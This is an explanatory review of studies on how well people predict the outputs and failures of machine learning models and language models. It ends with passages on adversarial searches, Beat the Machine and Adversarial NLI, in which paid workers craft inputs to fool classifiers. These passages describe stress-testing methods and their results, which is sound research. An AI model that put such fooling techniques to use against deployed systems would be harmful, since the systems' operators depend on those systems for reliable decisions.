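In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) ran a controlled comparison with 1,000 people recruited online. Each person saw a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network, in random order. The decision tree was a flow chart of yes-or-no questions. For the logistic regression, participants filled in an arithmetic worksheet, multiplying each input by its weight and adding up the results. The network had the same kind of worksheet for each of its units. The inputs were numbers labelled with letters, so participants couldn't use outside knowledge.

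For each model, participants first worked out the output for one input (forward simulation). The researchers then changed one of the numbers and asked for the new output. Participants could see their earlier calculations but had no blank worksheet. Half of the correct answers were "yes", and half of the changes altered the output, so a person who guessed or repeated the model's first output would score 50%. The researchers analysed the answers of 930 people who had passed a simple addition check and said they had made a full effort to answer correctly.

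| Model | Forward simulation correct | Altered input correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 717 (77.1%) | 719 (77.3%) | 594 (63.9%) |
| Logistic regression | 592 (63.7%) | 579 (62.3%) | 425 (45.7%) |
| Neural network | 556 (59.8%) | 499 (53.7%) | 337 (36.2%) |

The tree's lead was far too large to be due to chance, but chance could explain the small difference between the logistic regression and the network in forward simulation.

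Slack and colleagues concluded that people could not predict the network's output on altered inputs better than chance. This conclusion depends partly on how they corrected for running many tests. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this far from 50% if everyone were guessing. They multiplied each p-value by 28, the number of tests they had considered, and got 0.78 for this one. Dividing by 28 gives an uncorrected value of about 0.03, so participants may have been able to predict these outputs slightly better than chance.

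Participants in this study saw every weight in the network, which had only three hidden units (those between the inputs and the output). Anyone who did the arithmetic correctly would have got the forward simulation right. Even so, some people took more than half an hour. With a network of millions of parameters, people would have to rely on examples of its behaviour or general knowledge about such systems, and this experiment did not test how well they do that.

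The three models also differed in complexity, which Slack and colleagues measured by counting the operations a computer performs to get each output. In one tree, an input that went through five levels of questions took 17 operations, and one that went through ten took 32. People made more mistakes on trees as the count rose. The counts for logistic regression and the network did not overlap, so the researchers could not separate the effect of model type from that of complexity.

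The researchers chose data simple enough for all three models to be right on every test case, so participants had no failures to anticipate. This is the study's most important limitation for the question of failures. The study still supports the weak form of the claim for predicting what a system will do, at least for small models.

People can sometimes predict the decisions of a much larger network when they are shown explanations of those decisions. *On the interpretability of part-prototype based classifiers* describes tests of image classifiers that compare parts of a picture with prototypes, which are typical parts learned during training. Participants who saw a classifier's explanation correctly predicted its decision 85% to 96% of the time for four designs. For a fifth, in which one prototype could belong to several classes, they were right only 49% of the time. These scores are not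 comparable with those of Slack and colleagues, because an explanation of a decision can reveal much of the answer.

### Longer rules, and other ways of writing them

The decision tree did best in that comparison, but it was small. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, tested what happens as a set of rules grows. They wrote the rules by hand to resemble those a training program might produce. Each set determined which foods or medicines suited an alien, so participants had to rely on the text. In a typical line, dairy or vegetables suited the alien if the weather was rainy and the alien was grumpy, or if the alien was calm.

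The rule sets had between two and ten lines. Each extra line added about one second to the time people took to answer correctly, and each extra concept (a combination of conditions that recurred in the rules) added about six seconds. People were 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out the combination each time than when they defined a name for it first, although contracts and program code normally define a term once.

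None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy before speed, and think that people coped with harder rules by taking longer. Accuracy did depend on the type of question. In the two experiments on rule length, the odds of a correct answer were about a fifth to a quarter as high for altered inputs as for forward simulation. Someone who got 95% right in forward simulation would get about 80% right with altered inputs. The altered-input questions asked whether a recommendation would become right or wrong, so participants in effect had to apply the rules twice.

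The researchers recruited 900 people for the six experiments, but only 367 met the conditions for the analysis, mainly by getting a set of practice questions right. The researchers thought that many of the others were rushing to get paid, but the people who remained had already shown that they could use such rules. The researchers also made sure that the answer never depended on whether "or" allowed both options when participants checked a recommendation, although ordinary rules often contain such ambiguities. The aliens' needs existed only in the rules, so following a rule could never give an answer that was bad for the alien.

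*Specifying and Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Policies through Simulatable Machine Learning* (Tambwekar, Silva and colleagues, 2022) compared different ways of presenting the same rules for a simulated car. The 231 participants watched clips of the car on a three-lane highway and predicted what it would do next, four times without a description of its rules and four times with one. The description was a decision tree, a program made of if-else statements, prose, or a simplified and indented version of the prose.

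People who had the tree made the most accurate predictions overall. In an analysis that allowed for participants' experience with computing, the researchers estimated that people with the tree got 1.1 to 1.3 more of the four questions right than people with either prose version. But people with little computing experience did better with the simplified prose than with the tree or the program.

Participants also rated the simplified prose as more useful than the tree or the program, even though the tree led to better predictions overall. A developer who asks readers which version is most helpful may therefore choose one that makes the system harder to predict. A rule is also not equally predictable to everyone who can see it. One participant called the program "functionally useless" for the task, although it contained the same rules as the tree.

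This study came close to testing whether people can anticipate failure. Participants first watched a video in which the car either crashed or reached the finish line, with the same rules controlling it in both versions. But the researchers only asked them what the car would do next, such as change lanes or slow down, and not which situations would lead its rules to cause a crash.

### Apartments with too many bathrooms

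Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, did include large mistakes, and their results are the main complication for the view that readable models are easier to anticipate. In four experiments with 3,800 people in total, participants estimated apartment prices in one New York neighbourhood with the help of a learned model. Some could see its formula and others saw only its predictions. The simplest version was

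price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000.

Another version used eight features, but gave the same rounded predictions for almost all the apartments in the test.

The formula does badly on small apartments with many bathrooms. For a one-bedroom apartment with two bathrooms and 750 square feet, it gives $700,000 + $750,000 − $260,000 = $1.19 million, but the apartment sold for $649,000. The researchers also invented a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, which the model priced at about $1.5 million.

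In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then saw twelve more, with the two unusual ones last. Each time, they guessed the model's prediction, saw the actual prediction and then estimated the price themselves, except for a comparison group that had no model. People who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing the model's predictions. Those who saw the eight-feature formula were worst, behind even the people who weren't shown the formula.

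On the three-bathroom apartment, people who could see a formula stayed closer to the model's inflated price. The effect was small. The published statistics imply an average difference of about $37,000, or roughly a fifth of the standard deviation among participants. The effect appeared again in a second experiment, in which 750 other people saw prices reduced to a tenth of the original, with a difference of about $7,000 on a prediction of about $150,000. On the two-bathroom apartment, seeing the formula did not significantly change how far people departed from the model's price in either experiment.

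Having any model improved people's estimates for ordinary apartments but worsened their estimates for the two-bathroom apartment, compared with having no model.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggested two reasons why seeing the formula made people worse at correcting the mistake. The first was information overload, in which people looking at the formula's numbers failed to notice that the apartment was odd. The second was anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a figure already in mind. People who saw the formula correctly predicted that the model would give a high price, then kept their own estimates near it. Those who could not see the formula seem to have assumed that the model's price would reflect the strange layout, so their predictions of it were too low. If this is right, predicting the model's output less accurately helped them estimate the apartment's price.

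The later experiments tested these explanations. In the third, 1,000 people priced all the apartments before they learned anything about the model. Seeing its formula afterwards made no detectable difference to how well they corrected its mistakes. In the fourth, 800 people saw the model's predictions without guessing them first, so they had no guess to anchor on. People who saw the formula still corrected the model less, which means anchoring on a guess cannot be the whole explanation.

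The fourth experiment also tested a remedy by showing half of the participants a message in red about the apartment's unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. These participants corrected the model's price more, and seeing the formula no longer made a significant difference among them.

This remedy would be harder to use in practice, because the researchers knew in advance which apartments the model would overprice, and their message named the features that caused the mistake. They suggest training a second model to detect unusual cases, but that model would also have to recognise kinds of cases that are rare in its own training data.

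Participants in all four experiments saw the model's price estimate before giving their own final estimate. The experiments therefore measured whether people recognised a mistake when they saw it, which should be easier than anticipating one.

### Reading a model in advance and using it at work

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found their unusual apartments by reading the same formula that seems to have distracted the participants. They say they could easily see from its coefficients that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms, and that this would have been harder with a black box. For this model, it would have been only slightly harder for someone who could try inputs without seeing the formula, because an extra bathroom always adds $350,000. In a neural network, the effect of a bathroom can depend on everything else about the apartment, so a few trials would reveal much less.

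The people who found failures in the pneumonia and apartment models were examining them before use and had time to look for problems. They also had the relevant knowledge, which came from doctors for the pneumonia model and from a general idea of what homes are like for the apartment model. The participants in the apartment experiments had to price one apartment after another, and the formula gave them more to read. A readable model may therefore help someone who is inspecting it but hinder someone who works with it every day. A company that publishes a model's formula to help its staff catch mistakes could find that they catch fewer.

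The evidence on how well people predict a model's outputs is stronger than the evidence on how well they predict its failures. Slack and colleagues and Tambwekar and colleagues both assigned models or descriptions at random and measured how well people predicted outputs. People did better with some readable forms than with others. The evidence that reading a model helps someone find its failures in advance comes from two teams' accounts of inspecting models they had built themselves. Neither team had a second group spend the same amount of time looking for failures in a neural network.

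None of the experiments described here asked the same people to predict the mistakes of both a hand-written rule and a learned model on the same unusual inputs. Researchers could adapt the apartment study to do this. An experienced estate agent could write a pricing rule, and the researchers could train a neural network on the same past sales. Other agents would spend an hour with each system, with the same freedom to try inputs, and mark which apartments on a shared list they expected that system to misprice by more than $200,000. The researchers would score the marks against actual sale prices, using equal numbers of correct and incorrect predictions from each system.

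## Experiments on where people expect language models to succeed and fail

The makers of a pricing formula or a pneumonia model can test it on the one job it does. But a language model will attempt almost any question, and its users choose which ones to ask, so how often they encounter failures depends partly on where they expect the model to do well.

The experiments described here can test the strong form of the popular claim, that people do not foresee the failures of learned models. They cannot test the weak form, that people foresee these failures less well than those of explicit rules, because no participant was asked to predict the behaviour of a written rule. Where researchers included a comparison group, its members predicted the behaviour of other people.

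### Generalising from one answer

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studied what people conclude about a language model from a single answer. Each participant estimated how likely an unnamed model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise the estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgments on questions from 79 tasks, ranging from school subjects and law to puzzles designed to be hard for language models.

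When the researchers paired questions at random, most people did not change their estimates. The researchers therefore gave more weight to pairs that seemed likely to change people's minds, so the collection contains far more revisions than a random sample would.

People revised their estimates in consistent ways. A fine-tuned BERT model predicted whether a person would revise with an AUROC of 0.81, using the two questions and whether the first answer was right. A predictor that used only whether the first answer was right scored 0.60. BERT's predictions also suggest that a wrong answer changes people's estimates more often than a right one (46% of the time versus 32%). In one example, a right answer to a basic question about colour had little effect on people's expectations about a hard chemistry question, but a wrong answer was more likely to change them.

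These habits make sense for judging people but can mislead users of a model. Llama-2, a model from Meta, worked out where a footballer would be playing after a series of swaps, then failed on an almost identical puzzle. People who had seen its right answer to the first puzzle became more confident that it would solve the second.

### How a better model can do worse in use

An ordinary test gives every model the same questions. Vafa and colleagues point out that in practice the questions depend on the model, because people choose them after trying it. They write the accuracy a user actually gets as

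Σₓ h(x | f) · t(x, f(x)),

where h(x | f) is the share of the user's questions to model f that are question x, and t is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A better model has more answers with t = 1, but it may also lead the user to ask questions that it cannot answer.

In their example, two models answer all arithmetic questions correctly. The weaker one can do nothing else, while the stronger one can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which people learn first. Suppose a user has 60 arithmetic questions and 20 of each kind of calculus. She tries both models and correctly concludes that the weaker one can only do arithmetic. When the stronger one solves a multivariable problem, she wrongly assumes that it can do all the easier mathematics too.

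| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers if given all 100 questions | 60 | 80 |
| Questions the user gives it | 60 | 100 |
| Right answers among those | 60 | 80 |
| Wrong answers among those | 0 | 20 |
| Accuracy in use | 100% | 80% |

Whether she is worse off depends on how much a mistake costs. If each right answer is worth $1 and each wrong one costs her $c, she gains $60 from the weaker model and $(80 − 20c) from the stronger one. The two are equal when c = 1. If a mistake costs $5, she loses $20 with the stronger model.

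To find out whether real models behave like this, the researchers had eight of them answer 500 sampled pairs of questions, and used BERT to estimate how confident people would be about the second question in each pair. They scored each estimate as

y·b + α(1 − y)(1 − b),

where y is 1 if the model was right and 0 if it was wrong, b is the estimated confidence, and α is the weight on wrong answers. They then divided by the highest total the model could have received. With α = 1, which suits a user who will rely on a model whenever she thinks it is more likely right than wrong, GPT-4 had the best score, 0.569. With α = 99, which suits a user who wants to be 99% sure, it had the worst, 0.379. The best score at that weight, 0.392, went to Alpaca, a much smaller model.

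The reversal is small. With α = 99, almost the whole score comes from people's average doubt, 1 − b, about questions that the model gets wrong. The figures therefore imply that people would be about 62% confident in GPT-4 on the questions it fails and about 61% confident in Alpaca on those it fails. This one-point gap, based on 500 pairs and a computer's estimate of people's beliefs, is weak evidence that GPT-4 is worse in use. GPT-4's lower error rate also doesn't improve its score. The results better support the conclusion that people were no more doubtful about the better model's failures than about the weaker models' failures. One reason is that people see more right answers from GPT-4, which makes them more confident in its other answers, including the wrong ones.

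### Difficulty for people and difficulty for models

People may expect a model to fail where a person would. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, call this human projection. They gave 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test to ChatGPT 3.5. It solved 82% of them, compared with 67% for people recruited online, and its success did not correlate with how hard people found a problem.

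The researchers then asked 911 other people how likely ChatGPT was to have solved particular problems. The average answer was 80%, very close to the true rate, but people were poor at predicting which problems it had failed. They gave it about a 90% chance on the easiest problems and 65% on the hardest, although its real accuracy hardly differed between them. Another 222 people estimated how likely a randomly chosen person was to have solved the problems. Their estimates depended about twice as heavily on difficulty and predicted the actual results much better.

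Participants also interpreted ChatGPT's results as they would a student's. After seeing it solve one problem, they became more confident that it would solve another, and the increase was larger if the solved problem was hard for people. The published regression implies that a success on one of the hardest problems raised confidence about 13 percentage points more than a success on one of the easiest. After a failure, participants lost more confidence if the problem was easy for people, but the difference was only about 5 points.

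Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, reached a more favourable conclusion about using human difficulty to predict where models fail. They tested 32 models, up to GPT-4, on additions, anagrams, geography, science questions and practical tasks such as rearranging a timetable. They rated each item's difficulty by how likely people thought an average person was to fail it. In nearly every case, models were right less often on items people expected to be harder.

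The two results probably differ because the studies used different ranges of problems. Zhou and colleagues' additions had between one and 100 digits and their anagrams between three and 20 letters, while Dreyfuss and Raux used only school mathematics. People who expect a model to do worse on a sum of two 90-digit numbers than on 20 + 183 will usually be right, but their sense of difficulty may be of no use in predicting which school problems the model will get wrong.

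With a few exceptions, such as GPT-4 on easy science questions, no kind of question was easy enough that the models could be relied on to answer it correctly. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mostly on questions of medium or high difficulty. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a model that can add numbers of 50 digits or more but fails on "Add 3913 and 92", then succeeds when the user types "3913 + 92 =". People who had seen the model get the long sums right would have no reason to check the short one.

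Older models often failed obviously, by producing text that did not answer the question. Models trained to follow instructions gave plausible wrong answers instead, and did not decline more often as questions got harder. When Zhou and colleagues asked people to check the models' outputs, people often accepted wrong answers as right, including on questions they could recognise as hard. They were reasonably safe from this mistake only on easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, because anyone can check those quickly.

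Dreyfuss and Raux found that people relied too much on a question's difficulty when predicting whether a model would answer it correctly, while Zhou and colleagues found that people relied on difficulty too little when checking answers. Someone predicting success has little information besides the question's difficulty, but someone checking a fluent answer can be persuaded that the model got a hard question right.

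### Predicting choices that have no correct answer

Users increasingly ask models to make decisions for them, such as how much to invest or give to charity. These decisions have no single right answer, as mathematics problems do, so a model fails when it makes a choice the user would not have wanted. He, Shorrer and Xia (2026), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, tested whether people can anticipate what a model will choose. In January 2025, they asked 300 people to make nine decisions with small sums of money, and then to predict what an AI chatbot would choose on average for a human user facing the same decisions. Participants saw the chatbot's instructions and earned a bonus for each prediction that was close to the average choice of OpenAI's GPT-4o.

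| Decision | People's average choice | Average prediction | GPT-4o's average choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens to give a stranger, out of 100 | 27 | 32 | 49 |
| The same, but the stranger gets double | 29 | 33 | 64 |
| Tokens to bet, out of 100, on a 35% chance of tripling them | 32 | 36 | 12 |
| Rate of cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players earns more by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if neither does.

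The researchers measured how far people's predictions had moved from human behaviour towards the model's with

r = |P − X| / (|P − X| + |P − Y|),

where P is the average prediction, X is people's own average choice and Y is the model's. If people predict exactly what people do, r = 0, and if they predict exactly what the model does, r = 1. For the gift of 100 tokens, it is 4.4 / (4.4 + 17.3) ≈ 0.20, the highest value for any of the nine decisions. The lowest was 0.08. On eight of the decisions, people were right about whether the model would choose more or less than a person, but greatly underestimated the difference. On the bet in the table, they expected it to take more risk than people do, and it took much less.

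Participants also expected the model to choose as they had. In the gift decisions, a participant who gave away ten more tokens than another predicted that the model would give three to five more. If two people with different tastes each expect the model to choose as they would, they cannot both be right about the same output, so He and colleagues think this error will persist as models improve. They are less sure that the other error will persist, since newer models may choose more as people expect.

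In September 2025, they repeated the experiment with 300 new participants, who predicted other people's choices. These participants relied on their own choices about as much as the earlier participants had, but their predictions were considerably more accurate, which suggests that people's own choices are a better guide to other people's choices than to a language model's.

### Judging an answer after seeing it

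A user who did not foresee a mistake might still notice it in the answer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues asked 301 people to read language models' answers with explanations and estimate the chance that each answer was right. The models were GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o. The questions were either trivia or multiple-choice questions that most people could not answer without special training.

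The researchers compared people's estimates of whether the model's answers were correct with the model's own confidence. For a multiple-choice question, this confidence is the probability the model assigns to its chosen option, relative to the other options. A user normally sees only the wording of the answer, so a well-written explanation may make her 95% sure of an answer to which the model gave a probability of 46%.

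People overestimated how often the models were right, and were worse than the models' internal probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers had the models express doubt in words that matched their internal confidence, people estimated the models' accuracy better and got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

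Some of the overconfidence may come from the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions that the models were unsure about, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. Someone used to a chatbot that is usually right would have been overconfident on this set even if their expectations were accurate for ordinary use. The choice of questions cannot explain why people were worse at telling which answers were wrong, and that ability matters more for anticipating individual failures.

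Matching a model's wording to its confidence is useful only if that confidence is a good guide to whether the model will succeed. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) reports experiments in which models predicted their own success on tasks. All of the models stayed overconfident after repeated failures, though some, particularly Claude models, became much less so. More capable models were not consistently better at predicting their success.

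### Whether easy mistakes put people off

If people judge a model like a person, a silly mistake should reduce their trust more than an understandable one. Dreyfuss and Raux found this with Dewey, a chatbot that gives advice to parents. They showed 905 current or expecting parents some of its real mistakes, all equally useless as answers. Some were like answering a question about which car seat to buy with advice on where to install it, and others were like answering it with a recommendation for baby food. Of the parents who saw the stranger kind, 39% chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of the others. Most of Dewey's answers were very useful, so the strange mistakes led some parents to reject a good system.

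*How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) reports a similar pattern for a system that detects people near railway tracks. Participants' ratings of the system fell by about 30 points when it missed someone, even someone barely visible, and by about 12 more if a human would have seen the person easily.

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) expected to find the same thing when people had money at stake. Their 577 participants watched an AI tool try to draw ten diagrams from written prompts. The researchers made it fail on one, three or five of the diagrams, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams. If the bid was at least as high as a randomly drawn price, the participant paid that price and received $0.50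 if the tool succeeded. Under these rules, the best bid is exactly what the chance is worth.

| Failures seen in ten attempts | Value of a chance at the same success rate | Average bid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.45 | $0.27 |
| 3 | $0.35 | $0.24 |
| 5 | $0.25 | $0.21 |

The middle column assumes that participants expected the tool to keep succeeding at the rate they had seen, and did not mind risk. Participants bid less after more failures, but their bids fell by only 6 cents while the value fell by 20 cents. They also had to write their own prompts, so some may have doubted their skill as well as the tool.

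Contrary to the researchers' hypothesis, people's bids did not differ significantly depending on whether they had seen the tool fail on easy or hard diagrams. Bids averaged $0.23 after failures on easy diagrams and $0.25 after failures on hard ones. The unrounded difference was about one cent, with a standard error of about one cent. The experiment therefore cannot rule out an effect of 3 cents, which is as large as the effect of seeing three failures instead of one.

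Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may care more about whether they can see the pattern in a tool's failures than about whether it fails where a person would. People rely on a calculator, which is nothing like a person, because they know what it can do. In this experiment, the pattern was easy to see because all the failures were on diagrams of similar complexity. The average bid might also hide what people had learned, because a participant who noticed that the tool failed only on simple diagrams could bid less for those and more for complex ones without changing her average.

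The kind of mistake still mattered somewhat in two other results. People's ratings of how useful they expected AI to be fell more after failures on easy diagrams than after failures on hard ones. Among people who rarely read or watched anything about AI, those who had seen five failures on easy diagrams also bid less than those who had seen five on hard ones. This second effect comes from an exploratory analysis, so it needs confirmation.

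### Whether people would do better with more examples

One objection to these experiments is that participants saw too little of the models' behavior. Vafa and colleagues showed people one answer before each judgment, Dreyfuss and Raux showed them one result, and He and colleagues showed them none. It would be hard to predict even a person's mistakes from so little evidence, and people who use a model every day might know it much better.

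In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) asked 203 participants to answer 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, participants estimated how many questions another person or an AI system had got right, and two-thirds of them then learned the true score. The researchers had chosen AI systems that were about as accurate on each topic as the people in the comparison, so the scores were similar whether participants were judging a person or an AI.

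Without feedback, participants expected the AI to get 3.0 more questions right per set than they had, but expected another person to get only 0.8 more. Feedback brought the estimates closer to the true scores within the first four to six sets, and they changed slowly after that. After 15 rounds of feedback, participants still expected the more accurate AI systems to get about 0.6 more questions right than equally accurate people.

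Participants made a larger mistake about how ability varied between topics. The researchers analysed the estimates with item response theory, a method from educational testing in which a score depends on a person's ability minus the difficulty of the questions. They fitted it to the scores participants expected, so the ability it estimated was the ability participants thought the AI had. A version with a separate ability for each topic fitted best, so participants did notice strengths and weaknesses. But they expected an AI that was good at one topic to be good at the others, much more than they expected this of a person. The true correlations between topics were nearly the same for AI and people.

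This expectation led people to draw the wrong conclusions from feedback. After the first round, participants who saw one of the less accurate AI systems lowered their estimates for all four topics. They had already been underestimating it on mathematics and video games, so those estimates became less accurate. By the fourth round, their estimates still differed too little between topics.

Dreyfuss and Raux also tested whether practice helps. Their participants assigned each of 60 mathematics problems to either a person or an AI, then saw whether their choice had solved it. People solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, and the AI solved 66% of both. The best policy was to use people for the easy problems and the AI for the hard ones. Someone who assumes that problems hard for people are also hard for the AI will find this policy hard to accept, because they would expect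 an AI that beats people on hard problems to do even better on easy ones.

In a final decision covering ten problems of each type, 34% of the participants who had used a human-like AI called Morgan chose it for everything. When the researchers presented the same AI as a "black box" with no human features, only 15% did, and the share who chose the best policy rose from 55% to 73%. Only 117 people took part in this version. In an earlier version with 309 people, participants also overused the black box less, but they were no more likely to choose the best policy, apparently because many had misjudged which problems were easier for people. Overusing the AI also made only a small difference to the results, since using it for everything would solve 13.2 of the 20 problems on average, compared with 14.4 under the best policy.

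After assigning 60 problems and seeing how each choice turned out, most people in the black-box group worked out where to use the AI, even though its pattern of success was unlike a person's. But the problems came in two labelled types, so participants had to learn only two success rates. Kelly and colleagues' participants had four topics, with feedback on only 36 questions per topic before the last round, and learned less about each. A real user faces far more kinds of question and often doesn't find out whether an answer was right. Everyday experience does not seem to make up for this. He and colleagues found no sign that people who had used AI more made better predictions. Telling participants what a model's errors had in common might teach them more than a list of scores, but no one in these studies did so.

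### Newer models

Most of these experiments used models from 2024 or earlier, and none appear to have been repeated with the leading models of 2026. It is therefore unknown whether people's expectations now match the models' performance better.

Language models are still uneven enough that people could misjudge where they will fail. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, leading systems match or exceed experts on many standard tests but still fail at some basic tasks. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), an economic analysis of this unevenness, argues that a model can be very good on average and still be hard to use well, because small changes in wording can alter its performance unpredictably. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues also collected examples in which o1-preview (one of OpenAI's first reasoning models) and other models from 2024 failed on questions that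 people would find easy. These anecdotes do not show how common such failures were.

*The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) used easy and difficult versions of 12 kinds of task and found that people overestimate how much AI helps with the easy ones. AI can give the right answer and still be of little help, so this result doesn't directly measure whether people foresee errors.

Better models could also change the direction of the mismatch. If a current model solved nearly all of Dreyfuss and Raux's school problems, people who gave it a 65% chance on the hardest ones would be much too pessimistic, and their 90% for the easiest would be nearly right. The model would then fail too rarely to reveal much about whether people can foresee its failures, so a replication would need harder or stranger questions.

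## Experiments in which people look for a model's failures

In the experiments on expectations, most participants had to commit to a prediction before they saw an output. People who test a system, by contrast, usually type something in, look at the result, and try again if the model got it right. Researchers have paid people to search for failures this way. The searchers found thousands, but the totals give little indication of how many of those failures anyone had foreseen.

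### Why a search can succeed without foresight

Suppose the owner of the refund shop hires a tester to write requests that her classifier will get wrong, and each attempt has an 8% chance of succeeding. If the attempts are independent, the chance of finding at least one failure in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ,

where p is the chance of success on each attempt. This comes to 57% after ten attempts and 92% after 30. After 1,000 attempts, the owner would have about 80 bad decisions to look at and might think her tester understood the classifier well. But he hoped for a failure every time, and about 920 times he didn't get one. Even a tester who succeeded on only 1% of attempts would have a 95% chance of finding a failure within 300.

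A tester's attempts aren't independent, because the tester learns from the model's outputs. If a classifier refuses a customer who mentions a hospital, the tester will try "clinic" and "surgery" next. These later attempts partly reflect what the tester has already seen, so only the first attempt tests anticipation alone. The success rates in this kind of research usually cover all attempts.

A tester's success rate also has to be compared with the classifier's error rate on ordinary requests. If the classifier gets 8% of ordinary requests wrong, a tester who makes it fail on 8% of attempts has done no better than someone who picked ordinary requests at random.

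### Paying people to find confident mistakes

One early experiment, *Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011), did include a baseline. The paper describes a game for finding the errors of two classifiers, one for hate speech on web pages and one for adult content. Companies use such classifiers to keep their adverts off offensive pages. The researchers most wanted to find "unknown unknowns", the mistakes a model makes with high confidence.

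Checking random pages is a slow way to find hate speech that a classifier misses. Hate speech appears on fewer than 0.1% of web pages, so a classifier that is right about 95% of both hateful and harmless pages will miss at most about one hateful page in every 20,000 pages checked (0.001 × 0.05 = 0.00005). The checker would also have to go through about 1,000 false alarms. Some kinds of hate speech are so rare that a designer may never have thought of them, as in one real case involving hatred of dwarves.

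The researchers needed several attempts to get the game right. At first, players submitted web addresses and waited up to a few hours for other people to judge them. When the researchers let players see the classifier's label at once, the players mostly submitted harmless pages that the classifier had flagged, because these were easier to find than hateful pages it had missed. Some also submitted random pages and insisted that the classifier was wrong. The final version had a separate task for each kind of error and paid more for mistakes the classifier had made confidently, up to 50 cents each.

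In this version, the model misclassified 27% of the pages players submitted for hate speech, compared with 9% of a sample the researchers drew evenly from all levels of the model's confidence. For adult content, the figures were just over 25% and 16%. The sample was a demanding baseline because it contained many more uncertain cases than ordinary web traffic. A quarter of the errors players found were pages the model had classified as harmless with 100% confidence.

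A new classifier trained on the errors the players found could learn to classify them fairly well, which would be unlikely if the errors were unrelated. But it did badly on the errors from the sample, so the players had probably found kinds of errors that routine checks were missing.

Players saw the model's verdict before deciding whether to submit a page, and the 27% leaves out pages they looked up but did not submit, so it does not measure how well they anticipated errors. It may also understate how often they found errors, because the game paid a small bonus for pages that the model had classified correctly but without confidence.

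To give searchers more guidance, Vandenhof and Law proposed a method in *Contradict the Machine* that fits a set of readable rules to the model's confident predictions and challenges people to think of cases that contradict the rules. The task then resembles finding gaps in a written rule, but the rules only approximate the model, so a case that contradicts them may not make the model fail.

### Writing sentences to fool a language model

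In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) recorded both successful and unsuccessful attempts to fool a model. Crowd workers read a short passage and wrote a statement that was definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither, given the passage, trying to make the model choose the wrong label. After each attempt, the worker saw the probability the model had given each label and could try again, with a limit of five attempts in the first round and ten in later rounds. Other people then checked whether the worker's label was right. After each round, the researchers trained a stronger model on the new examples and started again.

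One passage described a goose that ran onto a rugby pitch while the crowd chanted its name. A worker wrote that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name. This follows from the passage, but the model answered "neither".

| Round | Model | Attempts that fooled it, confirmed by others | Average attempts per passage | Average time per confirmed failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT | 18.3% | 3.4 | 199 seconds |
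| 2 | RoBERTa, a stronger successor | 8.1% | 6.4 | 355 seconds |
| 3 | RoBERTa with more training | 8.6% | 6.4 | 284 seconds |
| 3, Wikipedia passages only | The same | 6.9% | 7.4 | 337 seconds |

The success rate fell by more than half after the first round. It rose slightly in the third round because the researchers added passages from news, fiction and court transcripts, but it kept falling on Wikipedia passages. The rise in the number of attempts is harder to interpret because workers were also allowed twice as many attempts.

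The total number of confirmed failures still rose, from roughly 3,500 in the first round to 8,800 in the third, because workers made about 103,000 attempts in the third round, up from 19,000 in the first. A developer who looked only at the totals would conclude that the model had got worse.

As the models improved, the workers also became less reliable judges of what counted as a failure. In the first round, other people confirmed about 62% of the cases in which the model disagreed with the worker, but in the later rounds they confirmed only about half.

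The failures extended beyond a single training run. In the second and third rounds, each attempt went to a model chosen at random from a group that differed only in their random seed, so a worker could not exploit one copy's weak spots. The groups still scored only about 20% on the test sets made from these failures, where random guessing would get 33%. BERT, trained on none of the new examples, scored about 29% on the same two sets, so some of the failures carried over to a different model. People who search by hand therefore seem to find weaknesses that many models share, and these are the weaknesses a person has the best chance of predicting in the next model.

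The kinds of failure changed over time. The researchers sorted 500 failures from each round. In the first round, 38% involved numbers, such as working out someone's age from dates, compared with well under 20% in the third. Failures that depended on the meanings of particular words became about twice as common. Retraining may have fixed the models' problems with numbers, so workers had to find other kinds of failure. The third round's passages also came from a wider range of sources, so they may have contained fewer dates.

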